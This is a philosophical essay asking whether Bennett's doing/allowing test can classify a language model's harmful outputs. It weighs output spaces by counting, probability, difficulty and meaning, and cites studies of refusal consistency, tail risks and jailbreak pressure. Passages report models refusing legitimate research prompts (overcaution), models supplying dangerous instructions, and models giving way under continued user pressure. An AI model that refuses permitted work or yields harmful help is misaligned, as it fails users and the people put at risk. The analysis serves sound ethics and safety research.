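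| Answers on the form | Share that releases the pesticide | Bennett's verdict |
|---|---:|---|
| Approve; deny | 50% | No verdict |
| Approve; approve with note; deny | 67% | No verdict |
| Nineteen kinds of approval; deny | 95% | Allowing |
| Approve; nineteen kinds of denial | 5% | Doing |

The model might choose plain "approve" in all four cases, and the result for the victim would be the same. A designer who wanted the company's model never to "do" harm could add more kinds of approval.

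A free-text box has an even larger effect. Suppose "approve with note" lets the model write a note of up to 50 tokens. That option now contains about 10<sup>250</sup> possible outputs, while "deny" is still one, so almost all possible outputs release the pesticide. If the form instead requires a written reason for every denial and none for an approval, almost all possible outputs keep the pesticide in the warehouse.

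Woollard's remedy is to be more careful about what counts as possible, and there are at least two ways to apply it. One is to treat answers as a single possibility if they differ only in ways that don't affect the outcome. The two approvals would then merge, leaving one approval and one denial, and the test would still give no verdict. If we merged outputs like this everywhere, every square would contain just two possibilities, one on each side of the line, and the test would never give a verdict.

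Alternatively, we could ignore the form and count every sequence the model could have written without it. Almost none of those 10<sup>5000</sup> sequences are approvals, so the poisoning would correctly count as a doing. However, Bennett measures a disabled person's conduct only against the movements that this person can make, so we would need a further argument to treat a form differently from a paralysed arm. Perhaps we could argue that the form is part of the harness, whereas the arm is part of the person, but Bennett's definitions don't provide that argument.

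It also matters how the software enforces the form. Some systems set the probability of every forbidden token to zero before the draw, so only the three answers can appear. Others let the model write anything and check the result afterwards. In the second kind of system, leaving aside any further attempts, the model could have produced any sequence up to the cap. If the company ships only when it receives a valid approval, almost all of these sequences would have kept the pesticide in the warehouse, so the poisoning is a doing. Two systems that show the user the same three answers can therefore get different verdicts because of a detail the user cannot see.

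### One text, several outputs

The output space contains token sequences, but readers see text, and several sequences can often produce the same text. One example is the string "abcababc", which Baptista and colleagues use to show how engineers build a vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "a", "b", "c", "ab" and "abc", there are three ways to produce each "abc" and two ways to produce the "ab" between them, so 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 token sequences produce this eight-letter string.

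All 18 fall on the same side of Bennett's line if the outcome depends only on what someone reads. But they count 18 times, while a string with only one possible split counts once. This can matter a great deal in a small space. "Approve" has six gaps between its letters, and a token boundary could fall in any of them, so it can be split in up to 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 ways. "Deny" has three gaps and up to eight splits. If the vocabulary contained all the necessary pieces and the software accepted every split, a form with one approval and one denial would have 72 possible outputs. About 89% of them would be approvals, because "approve" is a longer word.

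How a text is split into tokens matters less when one side of the line has far more texts than the other. A text of 400 characters can be split in at most 2<sup>399</sup>, or about 10<sup>120</sup>, ways. If one side has more than 10<sup>120</sup> times as many texts of that length as the other, it remains larger even when each split is counted separately. Neither side can be that much larger when a form allows only two or three answers, so it is safer to count each distinct text once.

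## Can "most possible outputs" be settled by counting?

The simplest way to measure a region of the output space is to count the outputs in it. This counting measure gives every possible output the same weight, so the share *s* is the number of outputs that lead to the outcome divided by the number of all possible outputs.

Bennett changed his mind about whether counting could work for human movements. In the 1980 lectures, he called it "no use" because he thought there were infinitely many movements on each side of the line. In 1993, he thought there might be a way to avoid the infinity, but he preferred to "steer around it" by measuring how specific each description of a movement is. Two years later, in *The Act Itself*, he argued that the number of movements is finite.

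### Are there finitely many possibilities?

Bennett's 1995 argument, as Woollard reports it, rests on the finite number of states that Agent's neurons can be in. Wind, gravity and the temperature of his blood also affect how he moves, but he can't control them at will, so all the variety in his behaviour space must come from his brain. Bennett concludes that the space has finitely many points and that "our metric can be got by counting them".

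Woollard also objects that brain states may be more complicated than Bennett assumes. Whether there are finitely many of them is an empirical question, and she would rather not rest an account of action and omission on a controversial view of the brain. Her point that movements take time holds even if the number is finite, because a brain with only two states could switch between them at any of infinitely many moments, unless time has a smallest unit.

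Neither objection applies to a language model with a length cap. We can count the model's options at each position without a theory of its inner workings, because the vocabulary is a list that engineers wrote down. Generating a reply takes time, but the same sequence of tokens counts as one output however long the computer takes to produce it.

The cap is essential because without one there would be infinitely many possible replies, and usually infinitely many on each side of Bennett's line. In practice there is always a cap. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) both give a maximum of 128,000 output tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that cap allows about 10<sup>640,000</sup> outputs. Nobody could list them, but we can often calculate what share of them has a given feature.

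### Why Woollard rejects Bennett's echoes

Bennett's method of echoes pairs each movement that would save the vehicle with an "echo", an equally specific movement that narrowly fails to save it. Woollard thinks the method relies on three assumptions: that "equally specific" has a clear meaning for bodily movements, that the echoes are as specific as the movements they copy, and that a finite number of fairly specific descriptions can cover all the ways to put the rock in place.

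She accepts the idea of specificity for a single object. Two statements that each place an object somewhere inside a one-centimetre cube are equally specific about its position. But a body has many parts that move in different ways, and ordinary descriptions combine these movements haphazardly. "He walks northwards" and "he moves his left leg forward at one centimetre per second" have no obvious common scale of specificity.

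Woollard argues that comparing only descriptions of the same form can produce contradictions. "He moves his head vertically upwards" seems as specific as "he moves his head vertically downwards", so the two should take up equal areas. But if we describe what the rest of the body has to do, there may be many more ways to lower the head than to raise it. The two regions would then be equal under one set of descriptions and unequal under another.

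A standard form for descriptions, giving a range of values for every dimension of movement at every moment, would remove the contradiction. But finitely many such descriptions seem unlikely to cover all the ways to move the rock, and nobody could check that a near miss described in ordinary words is exactly as specific as its original. If we instead match exact movements one by one, each pair is certainly equal in specificity, but there are infinitely many pairs, so the matching shows nothing about size. For example, we can pair every number between 0 and 1 with a number on the entire number line, with none left over on either side, although the line is infinitely long.

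Woollard grants that Bennett's method would work if the space were finite, so it works for a language model. Suppose a medical pump starts only if the first token of the model's reply is "start". We can turn each reply that starts the pump into 99,999 replies that don't by replacing "start" with each of the other ordinary tokens. Two different replies never produce the same altered reply, because putting "start" back at the beginning recovers the original. So at most one in 100,000 of all outputs starts the pump. Each output is a complete sequence of tokens, so none is described more specifically than another.

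### Covering a region with balls

Many people had doubted that anyone could compare regions of a behaviour space, and Woollard mentions the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson as one of them. Woollard's solution is to work with the muscle lengths that make up a movement instead of with descriptions of it.

She numbers the muscles that the agent can control directly and records how far each is from its starting length at every moment. If the right biceps starts at 8 units and has shortened to 4 units after five seconds, its value at that moment is −4.

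She then defines a distance between two movements. If there are *m* muscles, if *f<sub>n</sub>*(*t*) and *g<sub>n</sub>*(*t*) are the values for muscle *n* at time *t* in the two movements, and if each movement lasts one unit of time, the distance is

$$d(f,g)=\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{m}\int_0^1 \big(f_n(t)-g_n(t)\big)^2\,dt}$$

For example, if two movements differ throughout by 3 units in one muscle and 4 units in another, and are otherwise the same, the distance between them is √(9 + 16) = 5.

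With a distance in place, Woollard can compare two regions the way one might compare two inkblots by covering them with coins. Both blots contain infinitely many points, but the larger one takes more coins if the coins are small enough. In the behaviour space, balls replace the coins. A ball of radius *r* contains every movement less than *r* away from the movement at its centre. One region is larger than another if covering it takes more balls for every sufficiently small *r*. Woollard proves that a finite number of balls is always enough. Her proof relies on the fact that muscles can only stretch so far and so fast.

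To apply this to Stayback, she takes the movements in which Agent kicks the rock into the vehicle's path and changes them all in the same way, so that his leg never extends quite far enough. The distances between the movements stay the same, so covering the near misses takes exactly as many balls as covering the successful kicks. But the near misses are only part of the region in which the vehicle is destroyed, and covering the rest takes more balls, so the whole region is larger than the region of successful kicks.

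This is a better-founded version of Bennett's echoes. Woollard defines when one region is larger than another, which is enough for her "most", but Bennett requires one region to be "by far" the larger. To show that, we need to know how many times more balls the larger region takes. In Stayback, it presumably takes a great many times more.

### What happens to Woollard's measure in a finite space?

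Nobody appears to have applied Woollard's measure to token sequences, but the result follows from her definitions. The distance between two outputs could be the number of tokens in which they differ, or some measure of how different their meanings are. Any distance works here because the result depends only on different outputs being more than zero apart, which Woollard requires of any distance.

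Since there are finitely many outputs, the distances between them have a minimum, *δ*. A ball of radius *δ* or less contains only the output at its centre, because every other output is at least *δ* away. Covering a region therefore takes exactly one ball for each output in it. Woollard's comparison depends on what happens when the balls are small enough, so one region is larger than another exactly when it contains more outputs.

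Suppose a model can reply only "yes", "yes!" or "no". Suppose also that the first two are 0.1 apart, since they mean much the same, and that each is 5 away from "no". With balls of radius 1, one ball covers both ways of saying yes and another covers "no", so the two answers appear to tie. With balls of radius 0.05, the yeses need two balls and "no" needs one. Woollard's definition uses the smaller balls, so "yes" wins two to one, just as it would if we counted the replies without choosing a distance.

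For people, by contrast, the choice of distance can matter. Woollard's formula treats a change of one unit in any muscle equally, whether the muscle moves an eye or a thigh. If we instead measured each change as a fraction of the muscle's full range, small muscles would count for more, and this could affect which of two regions is larger. This problem doesn't arise for a language model's output space, but we also can't correct any odd results of counting there by choosing a different distance. For example, her measure counts two outputs as distinct even if they differ by only one comma.

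One could set a minimum size for the balls, so that "yes" and "yes!" always fell in the same one. The verdict would then depend on how we measure distance and on the size of the balls, and we would need reasons for both choices.

### Do long replies get too much weight?

Alexander Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, describes an odd consequence of measuring movements by volume. He considers a person who can move in any direction along the ground, up to a maximum speed *M*. Each velocity is a point in a disc of radius *M*, where the distance from the centre is the speed. Velocities up to half the maximum speed form a smaller disc of radius *M*/2, which has a quarter of the area. Moving faster than half the maximum speed therefore fills three-quarters of the space and counts as negative. Pruss thinks this is quite wrong, since moving fast is hardly a way of not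 doing something.

Bennett has two defences against this example. First, Pruss treats a bare majority as enough, whereas Bennett requires a very uneven division, and 75% is not very uneven. Second, Pruss measures velocities by area on the disc, where drifting at 7 miles per hour, within a given margin, takes up 1.4 times as much area as drifting at 5 within the same margin. Bennett gives equal margins equal space, so the speeds above *M*/2 take up half the space and the test gives no verdict.

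The problem in this example gets worse as dimensions are added. In a disc, the region within half the radius of the centre makes up a quarter of the area. In a ten-dimensional ball, it makes up less than 0.1% of the volume. Nearly all the volume is closer to the edge than to the centre, so being near the edge would be a negative fact even under a very strict version of the test.

Token sequences have the same problem in an extreme form, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a user pays OpenAI's listed price of $50 per million output tokens, so that a reply at the cap of 128,000 tokens costs $6.40. The user has budgeted half that, $3.20, for a simple question, but the model repeats itself for 100,000 tokens and the reply costs $5.

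The overrun happened because the reply ran past half the cap. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, only about one possible output in 10<sup>320,000</sup> is short enough to stay within the budget. That fact about the reply is therefore negative, and by Bennett's test the model merely allowed the overrun. This seems wrong, because the money went on text that the model kept producing when it could have stopped.

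A different price or budget would not help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, $3.20 buys 80,000 tokens instead of 64,000, but nearly all possible outputs are still too long if the cap remains 128,000. Even if the budget covered all but the last token, 99.999% of possible outputs would exceed it. So on the counting measure, a model can never *do* harm by writing more than a certain amount. But if someone comes to harm because a reply stopped well before the cap, the model counts as having done the harm, however little it wrote.

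Bennett accepted something similar for people. In 1993 he wrote that "He moves" is a negative proposition on his account, because keeping perfectly still is a small part of what a person can do. He could say that writing at length is just as uninformative about a model's conduct. But he also wanted his distinction to match the common one between making something happen and allowing it, and few people would say that a model that filled 100,000 tokens with repetition merely allowed the bill to grow.

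### What if a single word is enough?

Counting produces another odd result when a single token anywhere in a reply can trigger the outcome. Suppose a harness connects a model to a dam and opens a floodgate whenever the token "open" appears in the model's output. A visitor asks about the local museum, the model replies that it is open until five, and the water floods a campsite. The model could not have known about the gate, but Bennett's classification ignores knowledge. The flood happened because the model wrote a particular word, so flooding the campsite should count as a doing.

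If a vocabulary has only three tokens, "a", "b" and "c", and outputs are capped at one token, there are four possible outputs, including the empty one, and one of them (25%) contains "a". With a cap of two tokens, 6 of the 13 possible outputs contain "a" (about 46%), and with a cap of three, 25 of the 40 do (62.5%). The share of possible outputs that contain any particular token rises as the cap increases.

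For a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a cap of *L*, nearly all outputs are close to the full length, so the share that contains a given token is approximately

$$s \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^{L}$$

The table gives the results for a vocabulary of 100,000. Its last column covers a less sensitive harness, which opens the gate only if two particular tokens, such as "open" and "gate", appear one after the other.

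| Length cap in tokens | Share containing "open" | Verdict on the flood | Share containing "open gate" |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1,000 | 1% | Doing | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | Doubtful | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 63% | No verdict | 0.001% |
| 128,000 | 72% | No verdict | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | Allowing | 0.01% |

In every row, the model could have given the visitor the same short answer about the museum. If the developer raises the cap from 1,000 tokens to 1,000,000, that answer changes from a doing to an allowing, even though its words and effect stay the same. These figures count token sequences. Counting each distinct text once would change them, but longer texts would still be more likely to contain any given word.

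Raising the cap has the opposite effect when the harm comes from a missing word. Suppose a factory's harness halts a machine if the token "stop" appears in the model's output. The model never writes it, and the machine injures a worker. At a cap of 1,000, about 99% of possible outputs would have left the machine running, so the model counts as having allowed the injury. At a cap of 1,000,000, only about 0.005% would have, so the model counts as having injured the worker by leaving out a word.

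The same problem arose with a warning that a model could have given at any of 500 turns. We solved it there by considering one turn at a time, but here the possibilities build up within a single reply.

We might instead count only up to the token that opened the gate. If "open" was the fifth token of the reply, about 0.005% of the possible five-token sequences contain it. Raising the cap doesn't change that figure, so the flood is a doing. But many sequences without the word would lead to it later, and to classify those we would have to know how the model would have continued. In the factory case, the word never appears, so there is no token at which to stop. This method also doesn't help with the cost overrun. The budget runs out at the 64,001st token, and if we consider only the outputs up to that point, 99.999% of them reach it.

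### Should only stable divisions count?

A defender of counting could reply that these examples misuse the test, because Bennett never meant it to depend on small differences. On this view, we should accept a verdict only if one side of the line is far larger than the other, and stays far larger when we change details that have nothing to do with what happened, such as the length cap.

The requirement that the division be very uneven comes from Bennett, and it deals with Pruss's disc. The stability requirement is an addition that Bennett might resist. He accepts that the same movement can be a doing for one person and an allowing for another, if a disability gives one of them a much smaller repertoire. A higher cap also enlarges a model's repertoire, so he would need a reason to treat it differently. A plausible reason is that the developer chooses the cap, often without considering the outcome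 in question.

If we accept both requirements, the test no longer gives a verdict on the floodgate case, because the share ranges from 1% to 99.995%. It gives none on the factory case for the same reason. This is better than calling the flood an allowing, but it still leaves out the obvious fact that the model's word opened the gate. The pesticide form has no stable verdict either, because a designer can change the result by adding kinds of approval or denial.

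If the harness requires one more token, so that the output must contain "open gate", the flood counts as a doing at any cap a developer is likely to choose. Even with a cap of 1,000,000 tokens, only about one output in 10,000 contains the phrase, and the cap would have to be around ten billion before the share reached 63%.

The same reasoning covers outcomes that depend on longer passages. If an outcome needs one of *W* different passages, each *k* tokens long, the share of outputs that contain any of them is at most about *W* × *L*/*V<sup>k</sup>*. Suppose there are 10<sup>300</sup> ways to word a passage of 100 tokens. With a cap of 1,000,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the share is no more than one in 10<sup>194</sup>. An outcome that needs such a passage is therefore a doing, and an outcome that only such a passage would have prevented is an allowing. Counting is reliable in these cases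 even if the exact number of wordings is unknown.

But the cost overrun also passes the stability test. The possible outputs divide about as unevenly as they can, and doubling the cap makes the division more uneven. A lower cap could make the overrun impossible, but no cap makes it count as a doing. Requiring stability rules out verdicts that change with the settings, but not those that are wrong at every setting.

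One problem with the counts is that they have little to do with how people judge such cases. Woollard does not think anyone calculates the size of a behaviour space before deciding whether a man pushed a vehicle. She compares people to a dog that catches a bouncing ball without doing any physics. The mathematics describes what the dog is responding to, and she thinks her measure does the same for our sense of how many ways a person could move. But people have a lifetime's experience of bodies and none of a space in which almost every reply is 128,000 tokens of gibberish. When they judge that a model could easily have kept its answer short, they are presumably thinking of the replies it might sensibly have given. Counting gives each of those replies no more weight than a string of gibberish, whereas a probability measure would give them more.

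## Do other ways of weighing outputs give better answers?

Bennett was less confident about his measure than about the rest of his analysis. He wrote in 1993 that if he had got a detail wrong, he might be "using the wrong ruler". He mentioned measuring the square instead by how probable a piece of conduct is, or by how difficult it would be. He thought difficulty looked better, but he couldn't make either work and didn't explain why. We can find out why with a language model, because the software computes the probability of each token before drawing it.

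### Weighing outputs by probability

The probability measure weighs each output by the model's chance of producing it. If *O* is the set of outputs that would lead to the outcome, and *x* is the conversation so far, the outcome's share is

$$s = \sum_{y \in O} P(y \mid x)$$

Safety researchers already estimate quantities like this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's "elicitation probability" as the chance that a sampled reply shows a particular behaviour. The obvious way to estimate it is to sample many replies and calculate the fraction that show the behaviour. Bennett's test uses the same arithmetic but sorts replies by what would happen next rather than by their content.

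This measure avoids some of the odd results of counting outputs. Gibberish gets almost no weight, and raising the length cap changes very little if the model nearly always stops well before it. Suppose a model overruns a user's budget with pages of repetition once in 10,000 replies. The overrun has a share of 0.01%, so it correctly counts as a doing.

Problems first arise with models that have strong habits. The table below uses invented percentages for the dangerous instruction and declined question cases. The assumptions are that any reply without the recipe leaves the neighbour unharmed, and that whenever the model doesn't refuse the patient, it gives advice that keeps them well.

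| What the model tends to do | Share by probability | Verdict by probability | Share by counting | Verdict by counting |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Gives the recipe 97% of the time | 97% | Allowing | Almost 0% | Doing |
| Gives the recipe 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | Doing | Almost 0% | Doing |
| Refuses the urgent question 99% of the time | 99% | Allowing | Almost 100% | Allowing |
| Refuses the urgent question 1% of the time | 1% | Doing | Almost 100% | Allowing |

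If we weigh outputs by probability, the more disposed a model is to do harm, the more its harm counts as allowed. The model that almost always gives out the recipe merely allows the neighbour's illness, while the model that gives it out once in a thousand replies does the harm. If a developer retrained the second model until it behaved like the first, giving out the recipe would change from doing harm to allowing it, and for a while in between the test would give no verdict.

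The same thing would happen with people. Suppose Agent pushes vehicles off cliffs almost every time he gets the chance, and he pushes one off today. On this measure he merely allows it to be destroyed, whereas someone doing this for the first time would count as destroying it.

An omission can be surprising without being a doing. If a lifeguard who has never missed a swimmer in trouble misses one today, she has still only allowed the swimmer to drown. The same is true of the refusal in the last row, though that row may seem less strange because a patient who relies on a model that nearly always answers has some reason to feel let down the one time it refuses.

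Bennett himself suggested the opposite, that the space a proposition takes up might be "inversely proportional to its probability". This can't measure area, because the whole square has a probability of 1 and would come out smaller than its parts. We could still use the rule only to compare the two sides of the line, but that just reverses the verdicts. Harm with a 0.1% chance would get a weight of 1,000 against about 1 for the alternative, so the rare recipe would count as an allowing. The common recipe would count as a doing, but so would the refusal the model gives 99% of the time.

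Bennett needed a measure of how narrowly a fact limits what Agent did, regardless of who hears it. Probability doesn't provide this, because how much someone learns from a fact depends on what they already expected. A stranger learns something from "He pushed it", but someone who knows Agent's habits learns little. The appeal of probability was probably that Bennett's positive facts are the informative ones, and unexpected news is informative.

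### Leaving out the model's dispositions

A defender of the probability measure could reply that Bennett's square contains everything Agent could do, however unlikely. For example, a man who always pushes vehicles could still walk past one. On this view, we should ignore the model's inclination to give the recipe and use the probabilities its outputs would have without that inclination.

Those probabilities are hard to specify. The scores that make the model likely to write English rather than gibberish also make it likely to write the recipe. We wanted only the first effect, but the formula doesn't separate the two.

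One option is to flatten all the probabilities by raising the temperature. Suppose the first token settles whether the model gives the recipe, and only two tokens have any real chance of coming first. If the recipe has a 97% chance at a temperature of 1, its odds at temperature *T* are (97/3)<sup>1/*T*</sup> to 1. That makes its chance 99.9% at a temperature of 0.5, 85% at 2 and 67% at 5. A recipe with a 0.1% chance at a temperature of 1 rises to about 3% at 2 and 20% at 5. As the temperature rises, both chances approach 50%, where the test gives no verdict.

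With a full vocabulary, raising the temperature makes the other tokens more likely too. At a very high temperature, every token is almost equally likely, so the model writes gibberish and almost never produces a working recipe. The common recipe therefore counts as an allowing at ordinary temperatures, gets no verdict over a middle range, and counts as a doing at very high temperatures. The rare refusal moves in the opposite direction, from a doing to an allowing, because gibberish doesn't help the patient either, and the share of outputs that leave the patient ill rises from 1% to almost 100%.

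At the limit, the model has no dispositions left, and all four cases get the same verdicts as under counting. But drawing every token with equal chance still gives some sequences more weight than others. A vocabulary of "a", "b" and "c" with a cap of two tokens allows 13 outputs. Under counting, the empty reply has a share of 1/13, or about 8%. If the model instead draws from the three letters and the end token with equal chance, it produces the empty reply a quarter of the time and each of the other 12 outputs one time in 16. Short replies get more weight because the model can stop at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a cap of 1,000, the empty reply has about one chance in 100,000, compared with one in 10<sup>5000</sup> under counting.

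This helps with two of the cases where counting gave the wrong answer. With a cap of 128,000 tokens, about 53% of randomly drawn replies run past the halfway mark, so the budget overrun gets no verdict, which is better than wrongly counting as an allowing. In the floodgate case, the model is as likely to draw the end token before "open" as after it, so the share can't rise above 50%, even with a cap of 1,000,000. But nearly all of these random replies are gibberish, and we turned to probability to give sensible replies more weight.

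We could instead count only sensible replies and give them equal weight. This would ignore the model's dispositions, but it wouldn't fix the problem with length. Suppose each token leaves only five sensible choices for the next one, and a reply can sensibly stop anywhere. Each extra token then multiplies the number of replies by five instead of 100,000. With a cap of 128,000 tokens, only about one sensible reply in 10<sup>44,700</sup> would fit within half the cap, so the model would again merely allow the overrun.

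We could also use a different model's probabilities to weigh the outputs, perhaps those of an earlier version that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. But that model has its own dispositions, learned from its training text, and the verdict would depend on which model we chose.

### How real models spread their probability

If real models spread their probability evenly over many different kinds of reply, the probability measure would seldom give a verdict. Recent measurements suggest that they usually don't. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, studied the "branching factor", which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model has at each step. If *H* is the entropy of the model's distribution over replies, a standard measure of its uncertainty, and *N* is the length of a reply, the branching factor is

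$$B = e^{H/N}$$

A fair six-sided die, rolled again and again, has a branching factor of 6. A loaded die has a lower one.

Yang and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with "aligned" models, which developers have trained further to be helpful and safe. In their main experiments, they tested Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks ranging from exam questions to stories, sampling 50 replies for each estimate. Alignment cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and at the start of a reply sometimes from about 12 to 1.2. If those values held for 100 tokens, a branching factor of 12 would give about 10<sup>108</sup> equally likely replies, and one of 1.2 would give about 83 million. The branching factor also usually fell as a reply went on. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which has a chapter based on this work, describes how writing out reasoning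 before an answer extends the narrowing to later tokens.

Ordinary changes in temperature therefore tend to affect aligned models less than base models. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped discarding improbable tokens. On science and mathematics questions, the accuracy of the base Llama-3-70B fell from 78% to 63.5%, while that of its aligned version fell from 78.5% to 75.9%. Accuracy was less stable in smaller models, and that of one aligned model with 8 billion parameters fell from 63% to 50.5%.

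A low branching factor doesn't guarantee that a model's replies fall on the same side of Bennett's line, because a single early token can decide between helping and refusing. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested more directly whether replies to the same request agree. Four aligned models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each received 876 harmful requests and replied to each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got replies with different labels.

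Most requests still had a clear majority, with only 7% to 12% having no label that covered at least 16 of the 20 replies. Mixed results were concentrated in certain topics. Models complied with requests for copyrighted text 45.9% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of those requests had no such majority, while replies about self-harm were almost completely consistent. In one example, a request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. If only a full answer would have led to harm, about 40% of the replies would have done so, and the probability measure gives no verdict.

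Larsen also found that more labels changed at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with a change rose from 5.1% at a temperature of zero to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding at zero should have produced no changes, and he attributes the 5.1% to small differences in how graphics chips round numbers and to errors by the model that assigned the labels.

Twenty samples will usually miss rare behaviour. A reply with a 1% chance of appearing will be absent from 20 draws about 82% of the time. Broadwater (2026, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*) treated each draw as a trial with a fixed chance of failure, and found that models with similar scores on ordinary tests could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output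 Distributions*) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 draws, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

So for many requests, a harmful answer from these models is possible but very unlikely, and the probability measure correctly classifies it as a doing. But the measure misclassifies harmful answers from models that comply readily. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) included 15 biology requests that a model ought to refuse, and three of the models tested failed to refuse even these. If someone used one of those answers to cause harm, the model would count as merely allowing the harm because it was so likely to answer, while a more careful model that gave the same answer by a rare accident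 would count as doing it.

Refusals show the same pattern. Weidener and colleagues sampled five replies from each of 19 models to each of the 141 biology prompts in their main set, and the rate of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. If two models at these extremes gave the same refusal to the same researcher, and it delayed important work, the model that refuses nearly everything would count as merely allowing the delay, while the other would count as causing it. These rates may not describe the models themselves. Nearly all strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that the refusals came from the service through which people reach the models.

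The share can also change without any change to the model. Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of the opening instructions on five of the models. Refusal rates varied by no more than 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models, but by 27 to 87 points for the others. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. The conversation is part of the surroundings, so the verdict under Bennett's test can change with the question. But replacing a word in the question with a near-synonym seems a poor reason to stop calling the answer a doing.

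Researchers have become better at estimating very small chances. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with chances between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume resources to a severe degree, as in the budget overrun, and the estimates varied widely with the model and the mix of prompts. This precision matters to a developer whose model answers billions of queries, but it matters much less when applying Bennett's test, which treats one in 100,000 and one in a billion alike.

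### Weighing outputs by difficulty

Bennett's other idea was to count a region as large if it is easy to end up there and small if it is hard. This fits his stories about the vehicle, in which pushing the vehicle or moving a rock into its path takes effort, and leaving them alone takes none.

For a model, we could measure the difficulty of getting a certain kind of reply by the average number of draws it takes. If each draw has a chance *p* of producing that kind of reply, the average is 1/*p*, which is about 1.03 for the recipe with a 97% chance and 1,000 for the one with a 0.1% chance. But if a region's size is inversely proportional to this difficulty, its size is proportional to *p*, so this measure is equivalent to the probability measure.

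Surprisal does no better. The surprisal of an event is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, measured in bits, so an event with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a 25% chance has 2. Giving the common recipe has a surprisal of about 0.04 bits, and not giving it has about 5.06. If size is inversely proportional to surprisal, the recipe's side of the line gets

$$\frac{1/0.04}{1/0.04 + 1/5.06} \approx 99\%$$

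of the total, even more than its 97% by probability. The rare recipe gets about 0.01%. Surprisal keeps all four verdicts in the table and makes the divisions more uneven.

We could also weigh outputs by how hard a user has to push a model to get them. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested agents that use tools over long tasks and measured how often a model that had refused a dangerous request later carried it out under continued pressure. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. These differences may affect how we divide the blame between a user and a model. But each new message changes the model's situation, and Bennett's square compares what an agent could do in a single situation. Weighing outputs this way would also count harm by the models that give way most easily as allowed rather than done.

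A better version would measure how demanding a reply is to produce, regardless of what the model is inclined to write. A working recipe takes knowledge and many correct steps, as does good advice on reducing a dose, while failing to produce either takes very little. Giving the recipe therefore counts as doing, and refusing counts as allowing. This version even classifies the budget overrun correctly, because generating 100,000 tokens takes far more computation than stopping early.

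This measure fails when the harmful reply and the harmless one are equally easy. Suppose someone asks whether a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, and the model says "yes". It could have said "no" just as easily, so the two sides are about equal and the measure gives no verdict, although the model has plainly led the person to eat the mushroom. The measure also makes the case of the factory's machine less clear. Writing "stop" would have taken one token, so the model's failure to write it no longer clearly counts as allowing the harm.

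Bennett's earlier work contains a human version of this problem. In 1983, Bennett noted that commands like "Go to Sri Lanka" are usually, but not always, harder to obey than their opposites. Suppose a person could have closed the railway gate just by flipping a switch. If they don't, the gate is still open because of something they didn't do. A measure based on difficulty would give flipping the switch a large part of the square, so the test would no longer give that verdict. How easily the person could have avoided the outcome may well affect how much we blame them, but using it to separate doing from allowing would change which cases count as which.

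### Grouping outputs by meaning

Bennett also had a doubt about his square because it contains physical movements, such as arm swings, foot shoves and vibrations of the larynx, while moral life consists of things like betraying someone, keeping faith or sharing food. He insisted that the square covers these too, since to betray someone is to move in a way that has a certain relation to them. But he found it suspicious that his measure didn't use the concepts that give conduct its importance. Measures based on tokens raise the same concern, because people care whether a model lied, warned them or refused, and seldom care which tokens it used.

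Kuhn and colleagues introduced "semantic entropy" in 2023. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method sorts a sample of replies into clusters with the same meaning and then measures the uncertainty over the clusters. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded replies to the patient's question, of which seven decline and three give the same advice. The entropy is 3.3 bits if each reply is counted separately, but 0.9 bits if the replies are grouped into those two meanings.

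Those shares are still probabilities, so they would bring back the problem with dispositions. To avoid it, we could keep the clusters but count each one once. All the gibberish would then fall into one or a few clusters, and a text with many paraphrases would no longer count many times.

But we have to decide how finely to divide the meanings. Here are three ways to sort the possible replies to the patient.

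| Groups of replies | Share that leaves the patient ill | Verdict on the refusal |
|---|---:|---|
| Safe advice; anything else | 50% | No verdict |
| Safe advice; nineteen other kinds, such as refusals, jokes and wrong doses | 95% | Allowing |
| Nineteen kinds of safe advice, such as weekly or monthly reductions; anything else | 5% | Doing |

The refusal is the same under each grouping, and none of the groupings is obviously mistaken. The pesticide form had this problem because a designer chose the answers, and now we choose them when we group the outputs.

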